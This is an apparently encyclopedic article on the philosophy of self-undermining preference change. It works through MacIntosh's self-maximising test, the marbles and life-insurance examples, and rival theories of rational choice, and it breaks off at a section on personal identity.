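# Self-undermining preference change: when giving up a preference is the best way to satisfy it

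## Preferences, expected utility and the paradoxical choice situation

Self-undermining preference change occurs when a person gives up a preference, or ranks it below others, because doing so is the best way to satisfy it. The idea belongs to the philosophy of practical rationality, which asks what a person has reason to do given what she wants. Such cases arise because people respond to what others want as well as to what they do. A teenager who badly wants a group's approval may find that the group accepts only people who do not care about its approval, and that its members are good at telling when someone is pretending. He would then have to actually stop caring to have a chance of getting in.

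The example comes from Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, who defended such changes in a series of papers in the early 1990s. David Lewis, Gregory Kavka and David Gauthier had each considered preference change as an answer to one of the hard cases and rejected it, as MacIntosh (1992) acknowledges in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*. The dispute stems from a criticism of the standard theory of rational choice. Critics say that people who follow the theory sometimes satisfy their preferences less well than people who follow some other rule. Fumagalli (2021) tries to rebut this criticism in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*. MacIntosh responds by keeping the theory and applying it to the preferences themselves.

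### Rankings, utilities and two kinds of preference

A preference ranking is an agent's ordering of possible outcomes, with some measure of how strongly she prefers one to another. Suppose a commuter most wants to reach work dry and on time, would put up with being late, and hates arriving wet. We might assign 10 to arriving dry and on time, 6 to dry and late, and 3 to wet and on time. These numbers, called utilities, measure how much she prefers each outcome and need not represent pleasure or self-interest. MacIntosh (2022), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, allows a ranking to contain desires for other people's welfare or for obeying a moral law, as well as for one's own good.

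The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act. The commuter's bus always keeps her dry but runs late half the time, so it scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Her bicycle always gets her there on time, and with a one-in-five chance of rain it scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6, so she should cycle. If the chance of rain rises to two in five, the bicycle drops to 7.2 and she should take the bus. The new forecast changes which act is best without changing her ranking of outcomes.

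An agent maximises on a ranking by choosing whatever has the highest expected utility according to that ranking. The ranking that counts is the one she has at the moment of choice. MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, builds this into the definition of preference, so that to prefer x to y just is to be disposed, given the chance, to make x more likely than y. On that view, someone who knowingly makes y more likely must really have preferred y. This matters later because it means that nobody can count on a rational agent to act against the preferences she has when she acts.

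Some preferences are basic and others are instrumental. A woman who puts on a record because she likes the music has a basic preference, meaning that she wants something for its own sake. A student who wants good grades only because graduate schools ask for them has an instrumental preference, which disappears once the grades stop helping. The distinction depends on what the agent values in the thing, not on how she acquired the preference. A basic preference need not be inborn or permanent.

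So a person can have an instrumental reason for acquiring a basic preference, and everything else MacIntosh says depends on this possibility. Suppose the teenager comes to prefer following his own tastes for its own sake, because having this preference will win the group over. If his preference has really changed, he will go on following his own tastes after the group accepts him, even on evenings when it annoys them. If he had acquired only an instrumental preference for looking independent, he would drop it as soon as they accepted him, and a perceptive group would have foreseen this.

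### A fourth reason for preferring something

An agent can come to prefer x for three familiar reasons. The first is that x is good regardless of what anyone wants. This reason lies outside the theory of rational choice, which takes preferences as its starting point, and philosophers disagree about whether any such goodness exists. The second is that x has a feature the agent already likes. For example, someone who loves Fellini's films comes to want to see tonight's film when she learns that it is by Fellini. The third is that x would bring about something else the agent prefers, as when a student wants good grades because they would get her into graduate school.

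MacIntosh adds a fourth, that preferring x would bring about something she prefers. In this case x itself may be useless to her, or worse. Given his original preferences, the teenager sees nothing attractive in going his own way when it displeases the group. He gets accepted for being someone who prefers to do so, rather than for actually doing it.

MacIntosh grants that this is counterintuitive. Normally, when a person sees that an act is a means to what she wants, she comes to want to do it without any further step. With the fourth reason, wanting to do the act is the means, and the act itself is an unwelcome side effect. He thinks an ideally rational agent's preferences would still change directly once she recognized this reason, much as beliefs change on new evidence. If they did not, she might bring about the change through hypnotherapy, reward conditioning, a pill or a different set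 of friends.

### The self-maximising test

Ordinarily the theory of rational choice applies to acts, with the ranking given. MacIntosh applies it to the ranking as well. Write E(P, Q) for the expected utility, as ranking P measures it, of holding ranking Q:

E(P, Q) = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome if the agent holds Q) × (utility of the outcome in P)

The first letter fixes the yardstick, and the second fixes which ranking the agent goes about with and acts from. A ranking P is self-maximising if

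E(P, P) ≥ E(P, Q) for every alternative ranking Q.

The condition is that holding a different ranking would not serve P better, by P's own measure. On MacIntosh's view, it is not rational to keep a ranking that fails this condition.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the group's approval is worth 10 to the teenager by his present ranking P, and its absence 0. If he keeps P, the others notice his craving and accept him with probability 0.1, so E(P, P) = 1. If he adopts the independent ranking Q, they accept him with probability 0.6, but he will also skip some evenings that he would have loved by P, which lowers the value by 2 whether or not they accept him. So E(P, Q) = 6 − 2 = 4, and P fails the test. Now suppose the group cannot tell which ranking he has, so his chance of acceptance is 0.1 either way. Then E(P, Q) = 1 − 2 = −1, and P beats Q, because the case for changing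 depended entirely on the group's response.

Everything P ranks goes into the sum. If the change requires an expensive course of hypnosis, the expense counts against Q. If the teenager also has a strong preference for staying as he is, that counts against Q too. With these numbers, if that preference has a strength of 3 or more, Q no longer beats P and he has no reason to change.

Most rankings pass the test, because a person who wants something usually works to get it, so wanting it is usually the best way of making it happen. Opposite preferences can both pass. MacIntosh imagines one person born with a taste for chocolate and another born with a taste for anything but chocolate. Each pursues what they like, so both tastes pass. The test therefore can't be used to choose which preferences to start life with, only to criticize preferences that an agent already has and that hinder their own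 satisfaction.

### Paradoxical choice situations

A paradoxical choice situation, or PCS, is one in which an agent does better by her present ranking P if she does not make her later choices from P. In 1992 MacIntosh emphasised the role of other people, who will choose in the agent's favour only if she is not going to maximise on her current preferences. In 1993 he emphasised intention, describing a PCS as a situation in which it is to the agent's advantage to intend an act that it is not to her advantage to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls situations that fit the 1993 description "autonomous benefit cases".

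To get from the second description to a change of preferences, we need the further premise that a rational agent can intend only what she will prefer to do. Gauthier and Edward McClennen rejected this premise. They held that a rational agent may keep her preferences and still carry out a plan that she did well to adopt, even when the planned act goes against those preferences. Fumagalli also thinks that forming such an intention can be rational, provided that the agent has enough control over her intentions. The existence of a PCS therefore shows that something about how the agent will choose should change, but not that it must be her preferences. MacIntosh argues that an agent who always acts on the preferences she has at the time can change how she will choose only by changing her preferences.

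His argument draws its force from the order of events. MacIntosh contrasts choices like the commuter's, in which only her own act influences what she gets, with strategic choices, in which the outcome also depends on agents who predict what she will do. The strategic cases all run through the same steps:

1. The agent forms or revises her preferences.
2. Others observe those preferences, or predict them, and respond.
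3. The agent acts.

By the last step the others have already responded, so nothing the agent does can change what they gave her. If she still has her old preferences, she will prefer not to do what the others were counting on, and she won't do it. If the others are competent, they knew this at the second step and so gave her nothing. Bluffing works only to the extent that they misread her. In MacIntosh's view, an agent who merely resolves to act against her standing desires faces the same difficulty, because once the resolution has had its effect, those desires give her reason to drop it.

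This order holds for a collector whose neighbour will give him marbles if he stops wanting more than a few, for a country that can prevent an attack only by being willing to retaliate, and for someone whom a billionaire will pay tonight for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. The test is slightly wider, because a tennis player who would win more if she did not want to win so badly also fails it, although nobody is reading her mind and she plays worse because she is nervous. Her case is easy because, once she has relaxed and won, she does not have to do anything her old preferences would have opposed.

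### Changing the world and settling for it

Self-undermining preference change differs from the more familiar adaptive preference, with which it is easily confused. An agent with an adaptive preference stops wanting what she cannot have, like the fox in Aesop's fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they were sour. Kavka, who refereed MacIntosh's 1992 paper, asked whether the proposal was a version of Stoicism, on which one should care only about what will happen anyway. MacIntosh replied that the Stoic yields to the world, whereas his own proposal is to "change the world by changing your values".

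*The Desire Machine*, a paper on theories of well-being, describes an extreme form of adaptation. In its thought experiment, minor neurosurgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates her any more, but she becomes lethargic because she doesn't want anything to be different. If well-being consists in having satisfied desires, she is doing very well, and the paper considers this a serious problem for that theory.

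The notation above distinguishes the two kinds of change. Suppose a woman who wants to finish writing a novel enters the machine. Call her old ranking P and her new one Q. E(Q, Q) is as high as it could be, because whatever happens is what she wants. But E(P, Q) is lower than E(P, P), because nobody is now writing the novel. The self-maximising test evaluates the change by her original ranking, so by that test she should stay out. The fox's change also fails the test, because it doesn't make him any more likely to get the grapes. In a PCS, the change is justified only because it makes what the agent originally wanted more likely to happen.

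*The Desire Machine* also contains an argument that seems to rule this out, but it relies on a tendency that has exceptions. A desire tends to make its owner bring about its object, so losing the desire makes the object less likely. Almost any change of desire therefore seems bad when judged by the desires the agent has beforehand. MacIntosh accepts this tendency, which is why he thinks most preferences pass his test. The tendency holds while the object depends mainly on the agent's own efforts, but it can fail once somebody else controls the object and is watching what she wants.

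Some cases fall between the two. Suppose the fox also hates feeling frustrated. Ceasing to want the grapes then improves matters by his original ranking as a whole, because it spares him the frustration. But it does so by satisfying a different preference, the one for peace of mind. Giving up one preference to satisfy another is common and not very controversial. The disputed cases are those in which giving up a preference helps to satisfy that same preference.

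### Five grounds for forbidding the change

A ban on self-undermining change is any principle under which it is never rational to give up a preference in order to satisfy it. The first three grounds below are among the objections MacIntosh discusses in 1993, and the other two come from Howard Sobel's and Kavka's criticisms, which he discusses in the 1992 paper.

- The change may give the agent new wants that she knows will go unsatisfied, and a rational agent does not arrange her own frustration.
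- Only a preference that somebody still has can be satisfied, so an agent who has lost a preference by the time its object arrives has not satisfied it.
- A person is what she now cares about, so whoever ends up with the new preferences is somebody else, and nothing that person receives can satisfy the original agent.
- The usefulness of preferring x is a reason to want that preference, or to take steps to acquire it, and is the wrong sort of reason for preferring x itself.
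- A good person has a standing commitment to her values, which forbids her to make her own character worse even when those same values would gain by it.

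## The marbles offers and the claims of one's later preferences

In MacIntosh's simplest case, a collector has no marbles and wants as many of his neighbour's as he can get. The neighbour is tired of guarding them. She offers him 5 if he comes to want exactly 5, because he would then pass up chances to steal more. If he declines, he gets nothing. In a harsher version, he has to come to hate marbles, and she will then force 5 on him, although by then he would rather have none.

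Suppose n marbles are worth n to the collector now and would be worth −n if he hated them. If he wanted exactly 5, we can assign a value of 5 to having 5 marbles and 0 to having none.

| Offer | His response | Marbles | Value by his original ranking | Value by the ranking he ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want exactly 5 | Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Want exactly 5 | Changes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hate marbles | Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
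| Hate marbles | Changes | 5 | 5 | −5 |

The self-maximising test treats the two offers alike because it uses only the original ranking. Let P be that ranking and Q the one the neighbour asks for. In both versions E(P, P) = 0 and E(P, Q) = 5, so P fails the test and the collector should change. Few people would object to this if he comes to want exactly 5 marbles, since that is what he gets. But if he comes to hate marbles, having 5 of them is a bad outcome by his new ranking, even though it is a good one by the ranking he gave up.

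### Choosing to be frustrated

MacIntosh raises an objection to his own view. If the collector refuses the hatred offer, his present preference goes unsatisfied, and if he accepts it, his later one does. There seems to be no reason to favour either. If so, MacIntosh concedes, it is "too strong" to claim that one should always revise a preference when doing so would best satisfy it. But he then replies that the collector has to choose now, and accepting serves the preferences he has now. His utility will be low only as measured by preferences he doesn't yet have.

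Someone might object that, if only self-maximising rankings are rational, the collector's new hatred of marbles looks irrational too, since it is what gets him the marbles. MacIntosh answers that the hatred passes the test once the collector has it. The neighbour is going to force 5 marbles on him whether or not he gives up the hatred, so E(Q, Q) and E(Q, P) are both −5. The hatred can't be satisfied, but it passes because no other ranking would serve it better.

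The objection from prudence is harder to dismiss. MacIntosh imagines wanting to spend all his money on movies while knowing that at fifty he will wish he had saved it and bought a house. Most people think he should hold back a little. If foreseen preferences count in that decision, they should also count against the hatred offer. MacIntosh replies that giving them the same standing as present ones would mean choosing as if he preferred movies to a house and also a house to movies, and nobody can maximise on such a ranking. A weaker rule of prudence would protect later preferences only where this doesn't make the present ones any less satisfied. Accepting the hatred offer doesn't break the weaker rule, because protecting the later preference would leave the collector with 5 fewer marbles.

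MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, extends this into a reply to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that basing reasons on present desires encourages people to treat their future selves as less real. MacIntosh answers that a value has a claim on a person's choices only while he holds it. He should serve the old value until he has reason to change, and the new one afterwards, so he never owes something to both at once.

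On this view, a person should still plan around the wants he foresees. Suppose someone most wants a very demanding career, would settle for a moderately demanding one, and likes a string of temporary jobs least. He foresees that he will come to want children badly enough to ruin the very demanding career. He should train for the moderate one, because his future desire, which MacIntosh compares to "a force of nature", lowers his odds of succeeding at the career he most wants. That future desire doesn't give him a reason to want children now. Similarly, a writer who isn't hungry may buy food today because hunger would interrupt tomorrow's work. And if a person cares now about whether his later wants are met, his present preferences already give him a reason to provide for them.

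The same reasoning applies to the hatred offer. A man who hates marbles will throw them away if he can. If the collector's original preference was for keeping marbles, not just receiving them, he should expect to lose most of the marbles he gains, and E(P, Q) falls towards 0. The change then serves P only if the neighbour can stop him from getting rid of them.

### Giving weight to the later self

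MacIntosh is right that nobody can maximise on two conflicting rankings at once, but a person can combine them into one. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) favours choosing by a weighted average of the utilities of one's past, present and future selves, which gives a single ranking.

Give the collector's later self a weight of w and his present self the remaining 1 − w. If he accepts the hatred offer, the average value of the result is

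(1 − w) × 5 + w × (−5) = 5(1 − 2w).

Declining is worth 0, so he should accept only if w is below one half. At exactly one half he has no reason to favour either option, which is the position MacIntosh briefly conceded. If he would come to hate marbles twice as much as he now loves them, he should accept only if w is below one third. The weights make no difference to the exactly-five offer, since it satisfies both his present and later preferences.

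Much therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew leaves open how to set them. He asks whether the deciding self should count for more, whether past selves should count at all, and whether some selves deserve more weight than others.

The calculation also assumes that we can compare units of later dislike with units of present liking. Strohmaier and Messerli report in their 2023 survey, *Preference Change*, that Isaacs objected to a related proposal by Pettigrew on the grounds that the utilities of standard decision theory don't provide a common scale for different agents. Pettigrew thinks the problem is easier within one life, because a person's future self has much more insight into the minds of his past selves than into anyone else's. That helps less here, because the collector has to make the comparison before he has ever been the marble-hater.

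Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested asking which preferences one would prefer to have. Pettigrew objects that the answer often changes along with the preferences. The collector, for example, wants to become a marble-hater because that would bring him marbles, but once he hates marbles he may wish he had never changed, because the change brought him marbles.

Isaacs argues, much as MacIntosh does, that an agent should maximise according to her current utilities even if this means preventing her future self from getting what she will want. Strohmaier and Messerli find this inadequate. They describe Luke, who resents that his future self will want to retire and go fishing, and might save less money now so that he can't. On the present-preference view, Luke is rational if he really ranks things that way. This is uncomfortable but coherent, and somebody who already accepts the view will probably accept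 this too.

MacIntosh could also adopt much of Pettigrew's proposal. On MacIntosh's definition of preference, a collector who reliably chose by the weighted average would have that average as his present ranking, and would be a man who cares about his later self. Applying the self-maximising test to that ranking again gives 5(1 − 2w). The remaining dispute is whether a rational person must give his later self any weight at all. The argument about conflicting rankings can't settle this, because a weighted ranking isn't conflicted. MacIntosh is left with the question of why anyone should care now about getting what he does not now want.

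In Pettigrew's example of adoption, someone prefers his life of close friends and volunteer work to parenthood, but knows that if he adopted a child he would come to prefer raising it. It seems odd to give those later preferences no weight. Giving weight to later preferences supports adopting, because the parent will be glad of the choice that changed him. But it counts against the hatred offer, because the marble-hater will regret what his choice brought him.

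### The same tree with different sensible choices

Weights that are right for one case might not be right for another. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, argues that the usual models leave out something a person needs to know. He describes these models as decision trees in which each choice point carries the beliefs and utilities the person would have there. Economists commonly assume that such a tree contains everything a decision rule needs. Spohn tries to refute this by finding pairs of situations that have the same tree but call for different strategies.

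In his main example, a person prefers one option to another, with utilities of 1 and 0. He can fix this preference now, or leave it open with an even chance that it will reverse. Spohn tells two stories that fit:

- A man reads a beautiful travel brochure late in the evening and wants to spend €3,000 on a trip. He can resolve to book it in the morning without further thought, or sleep on it and see whether the excitement lasts. If he distrusts the power of brochures, he will sensibly sleep on it.
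- A man is about to walk down a street full of hawkers in a foreign city. He doesn't want their ornaments, even at the €5 to which he might bargain them down. He can ignore the hawkers, or listen and risk being talked round. He will sensibly ignore them.

Spohn claims only that somebody could reasonably choose this way, not that everyone must. If he is right, no rule that uses only the tree can be correct, whatever weights it uses. Maximising by present utilities would mean fixing the preference in both stories, since that yields 1 instead of an expected 0.5. To defend sleeping on it, MacIntosh would have to say that the man with the brochure already prefers not to act on passing excitement, and that the utilities in the tree leave this preference out.

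Spohn has another pair of stories, about changes of belief, which I think he needs less and which works less well.

A patient who may have a disease should take a free test that might settle the matter. A traveller who knows only that his train leaves at either 8 or 11 should write both times down, in case he forgets one overnight. Spohn gives both stories the same decision tree, but his numbers leave out the chance that the traveller will remember only the wrong time, which is why he should write them down. Once we add that chance, the trees differ, and writing the times down has the higher expected utility on an ordinary calculation. The brochure and hawkers examples don't have this problem.

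Spohn suggests that the tree leaves out whether the person regards his later standpoint as a better or a worse one to decide from. The rule Spohn builds on this in *Strategic Rationality* is that a person should first predict what he would do at each later point. He should then evaluate those acts from the best standpoint he can reach, which is the one he would have if he underwent the changes for the better and avoided the changes for the worse.

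Spohn's example is a guest deciding how to get to a dinner party where he will drink a lot of wine. If he takes his car, he will drive home drunk, because by then driving will seem to him to have a disutility of only 5, compared with 30 for a cab. While sober, he assigns a disutility of 50 to driving home drunk and 40 to taking cabs both ways. He should therefore order a cab now, using the sober figures because he regards drunkenness as a worse standpoint. If he instead expected to learn something over dinner, he should rely on his later judgement. Some changes, such as those that come with age, may be neither for the better nor for the worse. In those cases, Spohn thinks he should judge each situation by the standards he would have in it and choose the one with the higher value.

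Under this rule, the collector should accept the hatred offer only if he regards hating marbles as a worse standpoint. In that case he evaluates everything by P, which gives accepting a value of 5 and declining a value of 0. If he regards it as a better standpoint, he evaluates everything by Q, which gives accepting −5 and declining 0, so he declines. If he regards it as neither, he compares −5 for accepting, by his new standards, with 0 for declining, by his old ones, and again declines.

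MacIntosh's rule gives the same answer for every preference change that Spohn's gives for changes for the worse. That seems reasonable when the collector adopts the hatred only as a means to an end and sees no wisdom in it, but less reasonable if he already half suspects that collecting marbles is a waste of his life.

### Further offers

MacIntosh then supposes that the marble-hater meets someone who is about to force more marbles on him, but who will refrain if he comes to want them forced on him. His hatred now fails the self-maximising test, because giving it up would best serve it, and he should change again. MacIntosh denies that this makes the earlier change a mistake. The hatred was rational to acquire when it served the original ranking, and it became irrational only when the new offer arrived. In the 2001 paper, MacIntosh generalises this into a rule that a person's preferences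 are permissible if he reached them from his first ones by a series of revisions, none of which worked against the preferences he was revising. The rule doesn't require the final preferences to serve the first ones.

Even a single offer can produce a series of preference changes if its timing is different. MacIntosh assumes that once the collector hates marbles, the neighbour will hand them over whatever he wants after that. If she instead checks again just before delivery, the marble-hater can avoid getting the marbles by coming to want them, since she will then keep them. Changing back is worth 0 to him and staying as he is −5. But once he wants marbles again, he has the same reason as before to come to hate them, so neither ranking passes the test while the offer stands. He could end the cycle by coming to hate marbles while wanting even more strongly to go on hating them. This would satisfy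 the neighbour, and he would not prefer to change back.

Pettigrew describes a familiar case in which a series of preference changes comes close to leaving a man worse off by every ranking he has held. At 1 p.m. he wants to spend five minutes on social media, and would rather stay off it than spend thirty. Once he has logged on, he will want to stay for thirty. If he acts on what he wants each time, he ends up with the outcome he ranked lowest at the start and ranks lowest again after logging off. But he ranked it highest while he was online, so he is not worse off by that ranking.

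The marbles example can be extended so that the collector loses something and gains nothing. Suppose each change of preference requires hypnosis that costs $1, and that a dollar is worth one unit to him whether he loves marbles or hates them. He accepts the hatred offer and receives 5 marbles. A second person then offers to take them away if he comes to love marbles again.

| Stage | Marbles | Spent | Value to a marble-lover | Value to a marble-hater |
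|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| After he comes to hate marbles | 5 | $1 | 4 | −6 |
| After he comes to love them again | 0 | $2 | −2 | −2 |

Each change is an improvement by the ranking he has at the time, from 0 to 4 and then from −6 to −2. Yet he finishes with no marbles and $2 less, which is worse than the start by both rankings. Since he loves marbles again, the neighbour can repeat her offer, and each round costs him another $2.

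He can avoid this if he knows about the second person from the start, because he will then value the hatred offer at −2 by his original ranking and refuse it. MacIntosh's advice to plan around foreseen wants requires this calculation. More generally, an agent who foresees a whole series and counts all of it in E(P, Q) will not enter it if she expects to end up worse off by P than if she had kept P throughout. She therefore can't expect to finish worse off by every ranking she will have held.

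An agent who is unsure what is coming has no such guarantee. If the collector thinks the second offer has probability p, the hatred offer is worth 4(1 − p) − 2p = 4 − 6p to him, and he should accept whenever p is below two thirds. Sometimes he will lose by both rankings, but this is bad luck and doesn't show that he chose badly, just as getting rained on doesn't show that a commuter was wrong to cycle.

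Foresight helps him satisfy only the preferences he starts with. It would not stop him from accepting the hatred offer when no second offer is coming, even though he will spend the rest of his life with marbles he hates. He would refuse it if he gave enough weight to his later preferences. If that weight is w, the change is worth 4(1 − w) − 6w = 4 − 10w, including the cost of hypnosis, so he would refuse at any w above 0.4.

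## Life insurance, and whether a preference or its holder must last

The collector who accepts the hatred offer gets 5 marbles after he has stopped wanting them. His later self may well complain, but one could also object that the bargain did nothing for his earlier self, because a preference can be satisfied only while somebody still has it. If so, losing a preference could never be a means to satisfying it.

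The view has some appeal, as an example from MacIntosh shows. A man inherits his uncle's baseball cards, which he wanted only as a child. MacIntosh agrees that it would be strange to say this makes the man better off now, but he thinks the objection confuses satisfaction with concurrent satisfaction. An event satisfies a preference if it is what the person preferred, whether or not she still prefers it. It satisfies the preference concurrently if it happens while she still has the preference. Inheriting the cards satisfies the man's childhood preference, but not concurrently, so it does not make him better off now. The objection succeeds only if a rational agent must aim at concurrent satisfaction.

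### The life insurance argument

MacIntosh's main counterexample is a parent who buys life insurance. She wants her family to have enough to live on if she dies, but if the policy ever pays out, she won't be there to prefer anything. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A rational agent acts only to bring about concurrent satisfaction of her preferences.
2. The dead have no preferences.
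3. So nothing that happens after a person's death can concurrently satisfy her preferences.
4. So it is never rational to do something for the sake of what will happen after one's death.
5. But it is rational to buy life insurance so that one's family won't be poor after one's death.

The last two steps contradict each other, and MacIntosh rejects the first. He adds that the problem gets worse if we build the requirement into the preference, so that wanting x always includes wanting to go on wanting x until it happens. The parent would then want to be dead, so that her family inherits her money, and also alive, still wanting them to inherit it.

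Someone who wants to keep the first step could say that the parent is really buying peace of mind, which she enjoys while alive. MacIntosh replies that the security she enjoys just is her family's security from poverty after her death, so she can't want one without the other. For a parent who wanted only peace of mind, a cheap forged policy and a pill to make her forget the forgery would be a bargain, but few parents would accept that offer.

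Most defenders of concurrent satisfaction would do better to deny the first step, because they usually have a theory of well-being in mind. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (Choo 2025) compares several accounts of when people benefit from getting what they want. On one of these, concurrentism, a person benefits only if she gets the thing while she wants it. A concurrentist can accept that the parent is rational to pay for something that will never benefit her, but must then accept that rational agents sometimes aim at satisfaction without benefit, which is enough for MacIntosh's argument.

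Choo rejects concurrentism because it leaves out desires about the past, but agrees with it about desires for the future. In Choo's example, Gary wants at 21 to live in Japan and joins a Japanese company in the hope of being sent there. He loses interest by his late twenties, and at thirty the company posts him to Japan for two years. Choo thinks that living there does not in itself benefit Gary, even if at 21 he wanted to live there regardless of whether he would still want to. Choo still describes that version of the desire as satisfied, drawing the same distinction that MacIntosh draws with the baseball cards. Bruckner disagrees about the benefit, arguing in *Present Desire Satisfaction and Past Well-Being* that satisfying a desire someone no longer holds improves his past well-being. If Bruckner is right, the marbles are good for the collector's earlier self, but MacIntosh's case doesn't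 depend on this.

The insurance example is weaker, however, because the parent dies still wanting her family to be secure, whereas the collector gives up his preference while he is alive. A defender of the ban could say that a preference lapses when its holder abandons it but not when the holder dies. The defender could then approve of life insurance and still reject the hatred offer.

Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead* examines a related claim by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. This seems to imply that it doesn't matter how events after our deaths affect our desires. Luper argues that the inference depends on an ambiguity and that Parfit isn't committed to its conclusion. So ceasing to care about a desire can differ from dying with it, and MacIntosh needs an example closer to the collector's.

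Suppose a father learns that dementia will destroy his concern for his daughter within a year, although he may live for another ten. He puts money in a trust for her education. This seems as sensible as buying life insurance, even though he will be alive and indifferent when she goes to university. A defender of the ban can reply that he never abandoned his concern, because the disease took it from him. But the defender then has to explain why it matters how a preference ends.

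One explanation is that the usual reason for ignoring abandoned preferences doesn't apply to the collector. People usually change their minds because they see the thing differently. Gary stopped caring about Japanese culture, so it is reasonable to stop trying to get him to Japan. But the collector hasn't learned anything about marbles. He gave up wanting them only to get them, so his change of mind is no evidence that they weren't worth having.

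### Three theories of what to maximise

MacIntosh thinks that the objections to his view express rival theories of rational choice, and he names three theories. Let Pr(o | a) be the probability that an agent's act a leads to outcome o. Let u(o) be the value of o by the ranking she has now, and let v(o) be its value by the ranking she will have when it comes about; v(o) is 0 if she is dead or indifferent by then. Let s(o) be 1 if she will still have her present preference about o at that time, and 0 if she won't.

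- MIEU stands for maximising one's individual expected utility. The agent chooses the act with the highest sum of Pr(o | a) × u(o). She makes what she now prefers as likely as she can, whenever it comes about.
- MEIU stands for maximising one's expectation of individual utility. She chooses the act with the highest sum of Pr(o | a) × v(o). She tries to get things while she wants them, and her future preferences count as much as her present ones.
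- MEIUCP adds "by current preferences". She chooses the act with the highest sum of Pr(o | a) × s(o) × u(o). Only her present preferences count, and only if they last until their objects arrive.

Suppose the parent has a 2% chance of dying during the policy's term. She values her family's security in that event at 100, and the premium costs her 1. Under MIEU, the policy is worth 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1, so she should buy it. Under MEIU and MEIUCP, it is worth −1, because she prefers not to pay the premium at the time she pays it, but will have no preferences when the money arrives.

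The teenager who wants a group's approval shows how MEIU and MEIUCP differ. On the numbers given earlier, keeping his preferences is worth 1 under all three theories, and changing them is worth 4 under MIEU. Under MEIUCP, changing them is worth 0, because he will no longer care about the approval or the evenings he skips. Under MEIU, the value of changing depends on what he will enjoy afterwards. If he will value following his own tastes at 3, he should change, but the approval adds nothing to that value, so he would have just as much reason to change if the group never accepted anybody.

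| Theory | Buying insurance for one's family's sake | Giving up a preference in order to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| MIEU | Rational if the protection is worth more to her now than the premium | Rational if it makes the object sufficiently more likely |
| MEIU | Not rational | Not rational for that reason, though the change may pay off in later satisfactions |
| MEIUCP | Not rational | Not rational unless the preference returns before its object arrives |

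The exception for MEIUCP slightly corrects MacIntosh, who says that only MIEU allows someone to change a want in order to satisfy it. Suppose the collector takes a pill that makes him hate marbles from Monday until Wednesday. If the neighbour has promised to deliver on Thursday whatever the collector wants by then, the collector gets the marbles while he wants them. So even a strict requirement of concurrent satisfaction allows a person to give up a preference temporarily.

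MEIU has a further problem, which MacIntosh describes as stoicism. If an agent should maximise concurrent satisfaction over her whole life, she does well to want only what she can get. MEIU therefore implies that the woman who hopes to finish a novel should enter the desire machine, since afterwards she will want whatever happens. Someone who cares about later selves doesn't have to accept MEIU. Pettigrew's weighted average gives weight both to future utilities and to the present self's utilities for what will happen after that self has gone, so a parent who chose by it could still buy insurance.

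### Wanting a thing while one wants it

Some preferences can be satisfied only if they last. A man looking forward to dinner normally wants to eat it with an appetite. If a restaurant gave free meals to people who had taken a pill to remove their appetites, the pill would get him a dinner, but not one he could eat with an appetite. MacIntosh accepts that some preferences are for having something while one still wants it, and that losing such a preference can't help satisfy it. MIEU already gives this result. If P contains a preference for "x while I want x", and the agent will no longer want x under Q, the chance of satisfying that preference under Q is 0.

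So the agent has to work out exactly what he wants. Ceasing to care may be worth it if the teenager simply wants the group to accept him, but it would defeat the purpose if he wants to enjoy being accepted. To tell which he wants, he could ask himself whether he would still want the group to accept him if he knew that by then he wouldn't care.

Choo considers whether every desire about the future contains this condition, since it seems odd for Gary to want to live in Japan even if he will have lost interest in it. If every such desire did, the ban would follow from MIEU itself. But Choo doubts that they all do, and gives the example of someone who loves his wife and wants to take care of her when he is old, whether or not he will still want to then.

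### Does MIEU follow from the idea of means and ends?

MacIntosh thinks MIEU not only fits the insurance case but also follows from the idea of choosing means to ends, which he breaks into three principles. If only x and y are at stake and an agent prefers x, she must choose x. If one act is likely to bring about what she prefers and another is not, she must choose the likely one. When acts differ in both respects, she must weigh probability against desirability, so that she takes large risks only for things she strongly prefers. Anyone who thinks rationality requires more has to derive the extra requirement from these principles.

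The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a similarly simple definition, that a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. The parent's end is her family's security, and insurance is a suitable means to it. The definition doesn't require her to still have that end when she achieves it. So MacIntosh has a good case that MEIUCP adds a condition that needs a separate defence.

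MacIntosh's case against MEIU is weaker, because "her ends" could include the ends she will have later. He excludes them by defining a preference as a disposition to choose, since only present dispositions can guide a present choice. Someone who thinks an agent's foreseen ends already give her reasons can reject that definition, and the bare idea of means and ends is consistent with either view.

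MacIntosh also argues from life insurance that it must sometimes be rational to change a preference in order to satisfy it. If it never were, he reasons, every aim would have to include still having that aim when one achieves it, and life insurance shows that not every aim does. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the example removes only one basis for ruling out such changes. There could be another, such as the claim that the person would not survive the change.

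It's also not obvious that the three principles cover every preference change, since they apply to choices between acts. Taking a pill is clearly an act. But according to MacIntosh's 1992 paper, the change in an ideally rational agent is not an act, because it happens as soon as she sees the advantage, without her choosing it.

In *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, MacIntosh considers another reason a preference might have to last. A value can justify something only while a person holds it. Once the collector hates marbles, he no longer has the love of marbles that justified the hatred, so it may seem that nothing still makes the hatred rational. MacIntosh answers that the old value has to justify only acquiring the new one, which the collector does while he still holds the old value. From then on, the new value justifies keeping itself, unless replacing it would serve it better.

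### Becoming Dr Strangelove

The next objection is that if a person just is her present preferences, she stops existing when they change, and whatever happens afterwards happens to somebody else.

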